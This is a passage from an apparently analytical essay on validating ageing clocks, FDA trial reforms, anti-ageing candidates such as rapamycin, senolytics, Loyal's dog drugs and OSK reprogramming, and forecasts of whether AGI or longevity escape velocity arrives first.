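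Reviews from 2026 still don't treat any clock as a substitute for health outcomes. *Lifestyle-Associated Biomarkers of Cellular and Whole-Organism Aging* recommends that trials measure several kinds of marker repeatedly and directly test functions such as mobility and memory. A review of metformin by Manneh, Alasmar and El Hajj finds that some studies link the drug to younger clock readings. According to SciTechDaily's *Could a Decades-Old Diabetes Drug Help the Body Age More Slowly?*, the reviewers warn that such readings alone cannot show that metformin slows ageing or keeps people healthy for longer.

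### What it would take to validate a clock

If an ageing clock were shown to be valid, researchers could use it to test an ageing drug about as quickly as a drug for high blood pressure. The DunedinPACE clock registered a 2–3% change in fewer than 200 people within a year, while detecting a 50% change by counting deaths would take about 14,000 people and five years.

Before they can trust the clocks, researchers need trials that record both clock readings and later disease and death, preferably for several treatments that work to different degrees. Nobody has yet proved that any drug slows human ageing, so there is no success to check the clocks against. Long trials such as TAME would be useful even if metformin did little, because they would show whether clock readings predicted who stayed healthy. Researchers could also run clocks on blood stored from old trials of heart or cancer drugs,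 provided the drugs' makers shared their samples and results.

In Teslo's account of osteoporosis, it took 12 years to qualify bone density as a surrogate for fractures. She says the obstacles lay outside the science: the trial data were scattered among companies, few people would pay for work whose benefits everyone could share, and the regulatory process was long and opaque. AI can find promising markers and analyse data from many trials, but it can't make companies share their data.

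Solving these problems would make trials faster, and a trusted clock might also attract more private money to ageing research. Teslo cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers with solid tumours. The FDA relied on quick surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money, which the study attributed to shorter trials.

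Even an imperfect ageing clock can help researchers choose which drugs to test in long trials. Wasting a trial on a bad choice is a much smaller mistake than selling a useless drug to millions of healthy people.

### Simulated trials

Some companies hope to predict a trial's result before anyone runs it. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, uses DNA data to simulate patients who would qualify for a trial, then models the drug's effect on them. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several well-known trials whose results were not yet out. By October it had been right in five of six cases, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. It correctly predicted success for a melanoma vaccine and a pneumococcal vaccine, failure for two drugs and a weak benefit for a third.

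The simulation's incorrect forecast was for pelacarsen. It predicted that lowering lipoprotein(a) with the drug would help patients, but it didn't. Bragi Lovetrue, who co-founded the company, said "we got the mechanism wrong" because the model had left out inherited differences in the size of the particle. The forecast rested on the same mistaken assumption that makes surrogates dangerous, that a better measurement would mean better health.

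Five correct forecasts out of six is encouraging but weak evidence, because coin tosses would do at least that well about 11% of the time. More forecasts are pending, including one that zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill, will fail in two bowel diseases. Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump, told Reuters that he doesn't think AI is close to making definitive predictions.

Ageing would be an especially hard case. Diana Gallagher of the drug company Biogen pointed out that regulators have approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, an immune disease, so a model that learns from past trials may be biased towards predicting failure. There are no approved drugs for ageing, and nobody has decades of records on treated people to check a simulation against.

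Simulations can still save time by ruling out bad candidates before human testing, where most drugs fail. Some simulations take a month or less. But the drugs that pass must go through trials of the usual length. Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, another simulation company, says human trials will always be necessary.

### Regulatory change in the United States

The FDA made several changes in 2026 to speed up trials. Until February it normally required two large trials to show that a drug works, but it now generally accepts one with supporting evidence, according to BioSpace's *HHS debuts ‘unprecedented’ initiative to ‘restore American leadership’ in clinical trials*. This could halve the cost of the final stage of trials for an ageing drug. It would save less time, because companies often run the two trials in parallel.

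In April the FDA (2026) announced two early cancer trials, run by AstraZeneca and Amgen, that send results to the agency as they come in. The aim is to remove the gaps between trial phases. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's AI chief, estimated that this approach could cut total trial time by 20–40%, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*. Paperwork and administration take up about 45% of the time between the first trial and the application for approval, according to the same article. That makes the estimate believable for many drugs, but nobody has yet tested it on a complete programme.

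Other measures apply before a drug is first tested in people. Companies often submit more manufacturing data than the FDA needs at that stage. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) says sending only the necessary data can save 6 to 12 months. In September the FDA (2026) opened a pilot scheme in which research institutions help companies prepare their applications and the agency reviews each part as it arrives.

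These changes would speed up an ageing drug less than most other drugs. Suppose an ageing drug needs 1.5 years of preparation, three years of early trials, a year to enrol people in a final trial, six years to follow them and a year of review, or 12.5 years in all. If the preparation took a year less, the early trials took 40% less time, and the review took two months, as it can under an FDA scheme for drugs that serve national priorities, the total would fall to about 9.5 years. Follow-up would still take six of those years.

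The pace of reform is also uncertain. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner who started much of it, lost his job in May. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that turnover among the agency's leaders has left it unclear how fast the agency will carry out its AI plans.

A bolder reform would let companies sell an ageing drug if it improved readings on an ageing clock, provided they tracked disease and deaths among its users. This would bring the drug to patients years earlier and produce the data needed to validate the clock. But if the clock was wrong, millions of healthy people might take a useless or harmful drug before anyone noticed. A 75-year-old might sensibly accept that risk because, unlike a 30-year-old, they may not have time to wait for the results.

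## Treatments for ageing in development and what AI contributes

Faster trials and better clocks help only if researchers have a good treatment to test. The approaches furthest along are rapamycin, drugs that kill senescent cells, lifespan drugs for dogs, and partial reprogramming. Rapamycin, removing senescent cells, and partial reprogramming have each lengthened the lives of mice. Nobody has shown that any of them slows ageing in people.

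### Rapamycin in mice

A soil bacterium from Easter Island produces rapamycin, which doctors use to stop transplant patients rejecting their organs. The drug blocks mTORC1, a group of proteins that senses nutrients. When mTORC1 is less active, cells build less and recycle more of their worn-out parts. Lamming (2026), in *Bench to bedside*, counts at least thirteen research groups that have tested rapamycin's effect on mouse lifespan, and considers its benefits the most reproducible of any drug against ageing.

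The best evidence comes from the Interventions Testing Program, a US government project that tests possible anti-ageing drugs on genetically varied mice. In 2009 it reported that rapamycin increased median lifespan by 9% in males and 13% in females when started at 20 months, which is old for a mouse. It later compared three doses in mice that started the drug at nine months.

| Rapamycin in the food | Gain in median lifespan, males | Gain in median lifespan, females |
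|---|---|---|
| 4.7 parts per million | 3% (may be chance) | 16% |
| 14 parts per million | 13% | 21% |
| 42 parts per million | 23% | 26% |

One laboratory has reported a 43% gain in males, but its untreated mice had a median lifespan of only 509 days. The treated mice would have lived about 730 days, fewer than the 807 days that the programme's untreated males lived. Combining drugs is a more convincing way to exceed the gains in the table. In a 2025 experiment, rapamycin alone extended lifespan by about 17% in both sexes, and adding the cancer drug trametinib raised the gain to 27% in males and 35% in females.

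It is hard to say what these figures would mean for people. A 26% gain would add 21 years to a life of 80 years, but if de Grey is right about drugs that mimic eating less, as rapamycin partly does, people might gain little more than the 230 days or so that the mice gained. A study of 66 middle-aged marmosets may help to settle this. Preliminary results suggest that the monkeys on rapamycin lived 15% longer. Because marmosets live several times as long as mice, they would have gained more time than the mice did, which would be evidence against de Grey's view. The full results had not been published by May 2026.

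The mice that started treatment at 20 months are the most relevant to people who are already old. Treatment extended their remaining life by roughly 35–40%. The same proportion would give a 75-year-old with 12 years left another four or five years. This illustrates the most that the mouse data could support and is not a forecast.

Researchers also disagree about whether rapamycin slows ageing. A detailed study of male mice from one strain concluded that the drug mainly held back cancer and did not change the rate of ageing. Other experiments found that treated mice had healthier hearts, immune systems and tendons. Lamming points out that nobody has followed frailty throughout life in mice on long-term rapamycin, which would be the obvious way to find out.

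### Rapamycin in people and dogs

The most encouraging human results concern the immune system. Joan Mannick and colleagues gave people aged 65 and over a low dose of everolimus, a close relative of rapamycin, for six weeks. Their response to a flu vaccine improved by about 20%. In a second trial, treated people had fewer infections. But in a later trial, another drug that blocks mTOR did not reduce respiratory illness with symptoms.

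PEARL was the longest trial of rapamycin for healthy ageing when its results came out. *Influence of rapamycin on safety and healthspan metrics after one year* (Moel, Harinath and colleagues, 2025) reports on 114 people who took 5 mg, 10 mg or a placebo once a week for 48 weeks. Fat around the internal organs, the main measure, did not change. Women on the higher dose gained about 6% more lean tissue than women on placebo, but there were only eight of them, and men gained no lean tissue. Ageing-clock tests on 24 of the participants showed no meaningful difference.

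The gain in lean tissue could easily be luck. The trial covered four measures of body composition, two sexes and two doses, which makes 16 comparisons. If rapamycin did nothing and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 56%. The trial was also a weak test of the drug. Partway through, the researchers learned that their specially prepared capsules put only about a third as much rapamycin into the blood as the commercial version.

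Long treatment with high doses of rapamycin also blocks a second group of proteins, mTORC2, and blocking these raises blood sugar and weakens the immune system. Researchers therefore give people small weekly doses, although higher doses generally work better in mice. In a 13-week trial of 40 inactive adults who took up exercise, those on 6 mg a week improved less than the others on a test of standing up from a chair, and one of them caught pneumonia. Several companies are developing drugs that block only mTORC1, which might avoid the side effects of blocking mTORC2.

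Larger trials are coming. A $38 million American trial will give 726 people aged 60 to 65 either rapamycin, one of two other drugs, or a placebo for at least a year, and measure their physical and mental abilities. Under the assumptions behind the earlier tables, only six or seven of them would die in a year, too few to show whether the drugs lengthen life. At least 18,000 Americans already take rapamycin against ageing on a private prescription.

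Trials in dogs could answer questions about lifespan sooner. The Dog Aging Project, which follows thousands of American pets, is running a trial called TRIAD in which large, middle-aged dogs get a weekly dose of rapamycin or a placebo. Exame's *Cães podem viver mais?* (2026) stresses that nobody has yet shown that the drug lengthens dogs' lives. TRIAD had enrolled 158 dogs by 2025. If 10% of untreated dogs died each year, about 40 would die in three years, too few to detect an effect unless the drug cut the death rate by well over half. The project has since won $29 million in federal funding, according to Scripps News' *Study that examines what aging dogs can teach us about humans* (2026).

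### Drugs that remove senescent cells

Senolytics are drugs that kill senescent cells, which build up with age. The case for these drugs rests on an experiment reported in *Naturally occurring p16Ink4a-positive cells shorten healthy lifespan* (Baker, Childs and colleagues, 2016). The researchers engineered mice so that an otherwise harmless drug would kill many of their senescent cells. Mice that got the drug from the age of one year had a median lifespan about a quarter longer.

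People don't carry the engineered gene, so they need drugs that can target senescent cells without it. Xu, Pirtskhalava and colleagues (2018), in *Senolytics improve physical function and increase lifespan in old age*, gave mice over two years old a combination of dasatinib, a leukaemia drug, and quercetin, a plant compound. Counting from the start of treatment, these mice lived 36% longer than untreated ones, which at that age means a matter of weeks. The Interventions Testing Program found that fisetin, another plant compound, had no significant effect on lifespan in either sex at the dose and schedule used.

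Human trials have had mostly disappointing results. In a 2019 pilot study, nine people with diabetic kidney disease had fewer senescent cells in their fat after three days of dasatinib and quercetin. The drugs can therefore probably clear these cells in people as they do in mice, but the study had no placebo group and did not test whether anyone became healthier. Farr, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) then gave the combination intermittently for 20 weeks to half of 60 postmenopausal women. It did not reduce bone breakdown, the trial's main measure.

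UNITY Biotechnology, the best-known company in the field, reported in 2020 that injecting its drug UBX0101 into arthritic knees relieved pain no better than a placebo in a trial of 183 people. A second drug, for eye disease caused by diabetes, narrowly missed its trial's main goal in 2025, and the company began to wind itself up that year.

These failures don't refute the mouse results. A single injection into a worn-out knee tests whether senescent cells cause pain late in one disease, and provides little evidence about whether clearing them throughout the body from middle age would delay many diseases. Nobody has run a trial to test that, partly because senescent cells also help wounds heal and differ between tissues, so a drug that killed them everywhere for decades might do harm. As of late 2026, senolytics remain in small and medium-sized trials, with no proven benefit for patients.

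### Loyal's lifespan drugs for dogs

Loyal, a company in San Francisco, may be the first to sell a drug specifically for extending lifespan. Its leading candidate, LOY-002, is a daily pill for dogs aged ten and over that weigh at least 14 pounds. It is meant to mimic the metabolic effects of eating less, according to Barnes in *Scientists Are Developing a First-Of-Its-Kind Pill To Help Dogs Live Longer*.

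Two further drugs, LOY-001 and LOY-003, are for big dogs, which die younger than small ones. One suspected reason is a growth hormone called IGF-1, which large breeds produce more of. Loyal's *New longevity drugs for your canine patients* describes LOY-001 as a long-acting injection and LOY-003 as a daily pill. The veterinary geneticist Danika Bannasch called targeting IGF-1 "a bit premature", according to Axios' *Drug designed to extend dogs' lives takes major step toward FDA approval* (2023).

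All three drugs are on a route called conditional approval, which lets a company sell an animal drug before it has finished proving that the drug works. The FDA must first accept that the drug is safe and that there is a "reasonable expectation" of effectiveness. Loyal (2025) announced that LOY-002 had met the effectiveness requirement, and Loyal (2026) announced that it had met the safety requirement. The company expects to complete the last major part of the application in 2027. In 2023 it hoped to have its first drug approved by 2026.

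The main test is a trial called STAY, which Loyal describes as a study of more than 1,000 dogs at 55 clinics lasting about four years. Small (2026), in *This $100-a-Month Pill Can Extend the Life of Your Dog*, reports 1,300 dogs at 70 clinics and calls the trial complete. The trial may have finished enrolling, but Loyal has not announced any lifespan results, so the headline's claim is premature.

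STAY should still be one of the most informative trials in ageing research. If 15% of untreated dogs of this age died each year, nearly half would die within four years, enough deaths to detect a cut of about a quarter in the death rate. A comparable trial in people would take much longer or need many thousands of participants. Loyal has said it wants to claim at least one extra year of healthy life. An extra year would be a large gain for a ten-year-old dog, but it would not show that the drug works in humans, and de Grey's doubts apply to LOY-002 too.

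### Partial reprogramming and ER-100

Partial reprogramming is the most ambitious approach, because it aims to reverse ageing in cells rather than just slow it. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka found that four proteins, OCT4, SOX2, KLF4 and MYC, can turn an adult mouse cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. He later did the same with human cells and won a Nobel Prize. The process also removes many of the chemical signs of age on the cell's DNA, and researchers hope that a brief dose of the proteins will do this without changing the cell's type.

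The main danger is cancer. When researchers fully reprogrammed cells inside living mice, the animals developed tumours. MYC is a cancer gene, so many groups now leave it out and use the other three, known together as OSK.

In 2020 David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard used OSK to regrow damaged optic nerves in mice and to restore some sight to old mice and mice with glaucoma, an eye disease that destroys the nerve. The best-known lifespan result is from Cano Macip, Hasan and colleagues (2024) at the company Rejuvenate Bio, who used a virus to deliver the three OSK genes to mice aged 124 weeks. Treated mice lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, compared with 8.9 for untreated mice. The team reported this as a 109% gain in remaining life, while total lifespan rose by about 7%.

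Sinclair co-founded Life Biosciences, which is testing the eye treatment in people under the name ER-100. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *As billionaires chase immortality, this startup cofounded by a Harvard genetics professor* that the FDA cleared the trial in January 2026. In June, Life Biosciences (2026) announced that it had treated the first participant. A doctor injects the eye once with a virus carrying the three genes. The genes stay off until the patient takes doxycycline, a common antibiotic, and switch off again when the patient stops taking it.

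The trial is very small. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reports that it plans to treat up to 12 people with glaucoma and eventually some with a sudden form of optic nerve damage. Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* puts the total at 18. The ageing researcher Matt Kaeberlein told Ledford that the eye is a good place to start because side effects there are less likely to be fatal. He also said that "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high" for the technology as a whole.

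In October, Life Biosciences (2026) released results for the first three patients, all with glaucoma, after 56 days. None had a serious side effect, and the independent safety board recommended moving on to a dose three times as large. In a standard visual field test, two of the three could detect much fainter lights than before at 28% or more of the points tested.

The safety result is useful, but the improvement in sight is very weak evidence that the treatment works. There was no control group, and everyone knew they were being treated. Results of this test also vary from day to day, and patients often do better with practice. The 56-day follow-up is also too short to rule out cancer, which might take years to appear.

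Even a clear success would not show that the cells had become younger. Sinclair believes that ageing comes largely from lost information about which genes a cell should use, and that OSK restores this information. Pete Williams, who studies the optic nerve, told Ledford that whether the treated cells are truly younger and whether the method could lengthen life are bigger questions. An injured nerve might regrow because OSK switches on a repair programme that has little to do with age. The company says it is working on "one age-related disease at a time" and not yet on rejuvenating the whole body.

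### OpenAI's redesigned reprogramming factors

The best-publicised use of AI in ageing research is an attempt to improve Yamanaka's proteins, which turn ordinary cells into stem cells. Usually fewer than 0.1% of treated cells convert, and the process can take three weeks or more. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes this work, a joint project with Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is an investor in Retro, and Maginative's *OpenAI Partners with Retro Biosciences to Engineer Stem Cell Proteins with AI* reports that he provided its first $180 million.

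OpenAI made GPT-4b micro by further training a small version of its language model GPT-4o, mostly on the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. The training data also included biological text, protein shapes, related sequences from other species and lists of interacting proteins. The model could then propose new sequences to match a request. This approach suited SOX2 and KLF4, which are hard to design from structure because they are mostly floppy chains without a fixed shape.

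Retro's scientists asked the model for new versions of SOX2 and tested them in human skin and connective-tissue cells. They measured how many cells displayed markers, which are molecules typical of stem cells. More than 30% of the proposals beat natural SOX2, although they differed from it in over 100 of its 317 amino acids on average. Ordinary searches change only a few amino acids at a time and usually have success rates below 10%. For KLF4, nearly half of the proposals did better than the best mixtures from the SOX2 round.

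Combining the best new proteins gave more than 50 times the marker expression of the natural ones. The ratio is so large partly because the natural proteins perform badly. Ten days into the experiment, two of the late markers were undetectable in cells that had received the natural proteins. A second experiment, which is easier to interpret, used a different delivery method and cells from three donors over 50. More than 30% of those cells began to show key markers within a week.

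This is an advance in protein design, but the markers show that a cell is becoming a stem cell, which is useful for growing replacement tissue in a laboratory. A treatment for ageing inside the body has to stop before cells reach that stage, and proteins that push cells towards it faster could make tumours more likely. The new mixtures also still included MYC.

In one test closer to ageing, the team damaged the DNA of cells with a chemotherapy drug. Cells with some of the new proteins then showed fewer DNA breaks than cells with the natural ones. But repairing a sudden chemical injury in a dish differs from undoing decades of wear. Researchers would still have to show that the proteins make cells younger without changing their type, do so safely in the organs of living animals, lengthen those animals' lives and then work in people. OpenAI reported none of those steps. ER-100, which has reached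 patients, uses the natural proteins.

### Other AI searches

AI has also helped search for senolytics. Smer-Barreto, Quintanilla and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of senolytics using machine learning*, trained a model on published results and used it to rank 4,340 compounds. They tested the 21 most promising, and three killed senescent human cells. Wong, Omori and colleagues (2023) tested 2,352 compounds themselves, trained a model on the results and applied it to more than 800,000 molecules. One of the drugs they found reduced signs of senescent cells in the kidneys of old mice. Both projects made the search much cheaper, but senolytics have struggled because killing senescent cells has not yet helped patients, and a cheaper search does not address that problem.

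An effect on lifespan itself is stronger evidence. Avchaciov, Clay and colleagues (2025) used AI to pick compounds that should act on several proteins involved in ageing, then fed them to worms. More than 70% of the compounds lengthened the worms' lives, one by 74%. But many drugs that lengthen a worm's three-week life don't do the same in mammals. Among treatments for diseases of old age in which AI had a central role, rentosertib has gone furthest in human testing, but it is meant to treat scarred lungs rather than ageing.

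### Funding

Ageing research is no longer poorly funded, but the money is very unevenly spread. Live in the Future reports that Altos Labs, which works on reprogramming, has raised $3 billion and Retro $1.18 billion. These figures are best read as a rough guide, because the same source gets the date of ER-100's first treatment wrong by three months. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Life Biosciences News & Updates* reports that Life Biosciences raised $80 million in April 2026, and Small reports that Loyal has raised over $150 million. Together these four companies have raised about $4.4 billion over several years.

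Human trials of cheap drugs get much less funding. Besides the $38 million trial, Lamming mentions a three-year, $12 million rapamycin trial in Arizona. The US National Institute on Aging had a budget of about $4.5 billion in 2024, but the largest share went to Alzheimer's disease and other dementias, not to the basic biology of ageing.

The biggest technology companies together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres for AI. That is at least a hundred times what the four ageing companies have raised per year on average. At $500 billion a year, AI spending would cover the estimated cost of the TAME trial in about an hour. A small share of that money could pay for TAME and several other long trials at the same time.

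### What a cure would still require

No treatment has been shown to lower the human death rate by slowing ageing. The closest evidence is indirect. Everolimus improved people's response to a flu vaccine, and eating less slowed the pace of ageing by 2–3% as measured by one ageing clock. Even if rapamycin worked as well in people as in the most favourable mouse experiments, a 75-year-old would gain four or five years and someone who started in early middle age perhaps 20. That would be a greater gain than curing cancer, but the risk of death would still rise with age.

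Stopping that climb would take treatments that repair most of the body, whereas ER-100 reaches one type of cell in one eye. The same method would have to reach the heart, blood vessels, immune system and brain. Many people develop antibodies to the viruses that carry the genes, which makes a second dose difficult. The treatment would also have to be safe in billions of cells, any one of which could start a tumour. Reprogramming changes how cells use their genes but does not correct mutations or remove the protein deposits that collect between cells, so a complete treatment would probably need to combine several therapies.

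Sinclair's mouse experiment was published in 2020, and the first patient received ER-100 in 2026. If trials and approval take the seven years assumed earlier for an ordinary drug, it could reach the market as a glaucoma treatment around 2033. A version for the whole body has not started human trials. On present evidence, current trials could produce a drug that modestly delays several diseases of old age, but a cure for ageing depends on discoveries nobody has made yet.

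## Forecasts of which will come first

No treatment has yet slowed ageing in people, so anyone predicting when a cure will arrive has no trend to extend. AI forecasters can at least track the length of tasks AI systems can complete and how much faster programmers work with AI, then estimate when those trends would reach a chosen milestone.

### Dates for AGI

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Its first milestone, the Automated Coder, is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is reached when AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group defines AGI the same way.

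In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. In August the project reported slightly earlier dates again. A third member, Brendan Halstead, gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

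In the August update, Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers 2 times as fast, that the gain (this multiple minus 1) doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of about 20 times. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to about May 2028. This date depends little on the starting point. If AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast today, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would be about two years later. The date depends more on the doubling time, and the evidence for that comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic's employees rated their own speed-up. The group thinks the employees probably overestimate their speed-up.

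All the August dates assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group's best-known work, *AI 2027*, is a detailed story of how superintelligence might arrive within a few years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that adding detail makes any such story less likely to come true, and that the timeline in *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The group estimates that AI has since advanced at roughly 70–90% of the story's pace.

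The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong prediction records. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

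The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including it moves the date of even odds to about 2057, by rough interpolation. But the panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. The experts expected AI to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026, and the testing organisation METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

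Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many forecasters, falls between these two groups. Its "first general AI system" must pass several tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to expose it as a machine, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the criteria. In July 2026 the median date was October 2032. Another 2026 reading from Metaculus gives November 2030, with a 50% range from March 2028 to October 2036. The median in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 by that October, so a shift of two or three years is weak evidence that AGI has become nearer or further away.

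### Dates for longevity escape velocity

Most forecasts about ageing concern escape velocity, the point at which treatments improve fast enough to offset each year of ageing, rather than a complete cure. The futurist Ray Kurzweil now expects it around 2032, according to Ynetnews and Business Today (2026). His record on ageing is poor. In 2009 he claimed that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40, which did not happen. In 2024 he said that diligent people would reach escape velocity by 2029, so his forecast slipped by about three years between 2024 and 2026.

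De Grey's dates have slipped more slowly, by three to five years between 2006 and 2024. In a 2006 talk, he gave a 50% chance of escape velocity within 25 or 30 years, or by 2031 or 2036 (de Grey, 2007, *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed*). Fight Aging!'s *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans by 20 Years* (2024) reports that he expected the first sufficiently powerful therapies in 12 to 15 years, or 2036 to 2039. He gave the late 2030s again in an interview with Ottsjö (2025, *Aubrey de Grey*).

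That record is better than the joke about technologies that are always 25 years away would suggest, but it is hard to score because de Grey made the 2006 forecast conditional on good funding over the following decade and added that unexpected obstacles could stretch the wait to 100 years. He also thought that society might widely anticipate the end of ageing in as little as ten years, causing "pandemonium", but this had not happened by 2016.

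The next test of de Grey's forecast is his foundation's attempt to substantially extend the lives of middle-aged mice by combining several repair therapies. He told Ottsjö in February 2025 that he expected to succeed within three years. In the synopsis of a 2026 talk, posted as Lifeboat Foundation's *How close are we to robust mouse rejuvenation* (2026), he conceded that his repair approach had so far made no progress in extending life, "even in mice". He argued that this was unsurprising, because a strategy that divides ageing into several problems may show little benefit until researchers have solved most of them. He may be right, but his date for people depends on a result that nobody has yet achieved in animals.

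Forecasters with no stake in the field expect a longer wait. Metaculus' *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity* (2021) had a median forecast of May 2054 in October 2025, from 142 forecasters. The median had been May 2060 the previous December, when the 50% range ran from 2039 to 2189 and forecasters gave a 17% chance of a date after 2499 or never. The answers are also not very consistent. A separate group of 72 forecasters didn't expect lifespans to start rising by 0.75 years per year until June 2062, although that looks like an easier target.

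Demographers who doubt radical life extension, such as Olshansky and colleagues, offer no date for it.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2030 |
| Metaculus | 2026 | First general AI system | 2030 to 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | spring 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 |
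| Kurzweil | 2026 | Escape velocity | about 2032 |
| De Grey | 2025 | Escape velocity | late 2030s |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | Escape velocity in one country | 2054 |

Even if someone reached longevity escape velocity on one of the early forecast dates, nobody could confirm it quickly. Fight Aging! points out that researchers would probably need at least ten to twenty years to learn how a set of rejuvenation therapies affected lifespan. The arrival of AGI would probably be obvious much sooner.

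### Why the two timelines are not independent

Kurzweil expects escape velocity as early as 2032 because he expects AI to transform drug discovery and medicine. If AI progress stalled, he would lose most of his case for that date. It would therefore be a mistake to compare his forecast with an AGI forecast of 2032 and conclude that the two will arrive together.

The Metaculus date also depends on AI. In *Will artificial superintelligence precede the achievement of longevity escape velocity*, Mendonca asked the site's forecasters which would come first. They gave superintelligence an 89% chance in October 2024 and 92% a year later. They also gave a 65% chance that radical life extension would be widely available five years after AGI.

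Somebody who held these beliefs and thought that ordinary research would never cure ageing could still arrive at nearly the same date as the site's median of 2054. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 75% chance of general AI by June 2045. If 65% of those cases lead to radical life extension within five years, the chance of reaching it through AI alone by June 2050 is roughly 49%. The questions had different forecasters and slightly different milestones, so the agreement may be partly luck. The 65% is also unstable, since the forecast for Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension* was only 35% in January 2025.

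De Grey is the main exception. He based his 2006 estimate on the biology of ageing, and said he wasn't qualified to judge other people's dates for the singularity. He did expect the technologies to help one another, writing in *The Unmasking of True Human Nature* (2009) that superintelligent computers would advance every technology and that defeating ageing would encourage society to pursue other ambitious projects. But he told Ottsjö that AI will not solve ageing without proper experiments, so his late-2030s date still depends heavily on laboratory work.

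### The singularity and the Methuselarity

De Grey coined the word "Methuselarity" for the moment when humanity reaches escape velocity. The New Atlantis (2009) reported a talk that year in which he compared it with the singularity. Both are thresholds after which progress sustains itself, but progress accelerates in the singularity because AI improves AI, while the rate of progress people need to stay healthy falls after the Methuselarity.

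An invented example shows why. Suppose the body can tolerate 80 years' worth of unrepaired damage. If treatments from birth repair half of all new damage, the rest takes 160 years to become fatal. If they repair three-quarters, it takes 320 years. Each time researchers halve the unrepaired share, they double the time they have to halve it again. De Grey claimed that treatments that doubled in power every 42 years would be more than good enough.

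The first step is the hardest, particularly for people who are already old and can wait only a few years. The example also assumes that no new kind of damage appears at age 150 or 200 that the treatments do not repair.

De Grey considered the Methuselarity the more likely of the two events. In 2006 he argued that accelerating technologies often stall because people stop caring about them, as when aircraft stopped getting dramatically faster after Concorde. He did not expect people to lose interest in staying alive. His argument is weaker now, because AI attracts far more money than ageing research.

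### The chance that ageing comes first

A simple model makes the comparison more precise. Let *a* be the chance per year that AGI arrives, and *b* the chance per year that researchers cure ageing without it. "Cure" here means reaching escape velocity. If both chances stay constant, then

chance that ageing comes first = b / (a + b)

If an event has the same chance of happening each year, the median wait for it is ln 2 divided by that chance. In July 2026, Metaculus's date for AGI was October 2032, a median wait of six years, which makes the yearly chance of AGI, *a*, about 11.6%. The site's older date for escape velocity was 2060, a wait of 34 years, which makes its yearly chance, *b*, about 2%. Escape velocity then has about a 15% chance of coming first. If the Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 is used for AGI instead, the wait is 24 years, *a* falls to 2.9%, and the chance that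 escape velocity comes first rises to about 41%.

These figures are probably too high, because the 34-year wait already includes the help that forecasters expect from AI. The 92% answer on Metaculus can be used to estimate *b* without that help. If a cure for ageing has an 8% chance of coming first and the median wait for AGI is six years, the median wait for a cure without AGI would be about 69 years. This estimate assumes that AGI and superintelligence arrive together, although Metaculus forecasters expect about 28 months between weakly general AI, an easier milestone than AGI, and superintelligence.

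AGI could also bring the cure forward. Suppose that *d* years after AGI arrives, the yearly chance of a cure becomes *k* times as large. The delay allows time to build laboratories and run trials. The average wait for a cure is then

(1/b) · [1 − (1 − 1/k) · (a/(a + b)) · exp(−bd)]

The table shows this average for a delay of five years. The columns show different median waits for AGI and for a cure without AGI. All the figures are illustrative.

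| Effect of AGI on the yearly chance of a cure | AGI 6 years, cure 34 years | AGI 24 years, cure 34 years | AGI 6 years, cure 69 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 years | 49 years | 100 years |
| 2 times | 30 years | 36 years | 56 years |
| 10 times | 15 years | 26 years | 21 years |
| 100 times | 12 years | 23 years | 13 years |

The averages in the top row are longer than the medians because a constant chance allows some very long waits. With early AGI and a tenfold effect, the expected date in the first column moves from about 2075 to about 2041. A hundredfold effect brings that date forward by only three more years, because most of the remaining wait is the time until AGI plus the five-year delay. A ten-year delay would add about three years.

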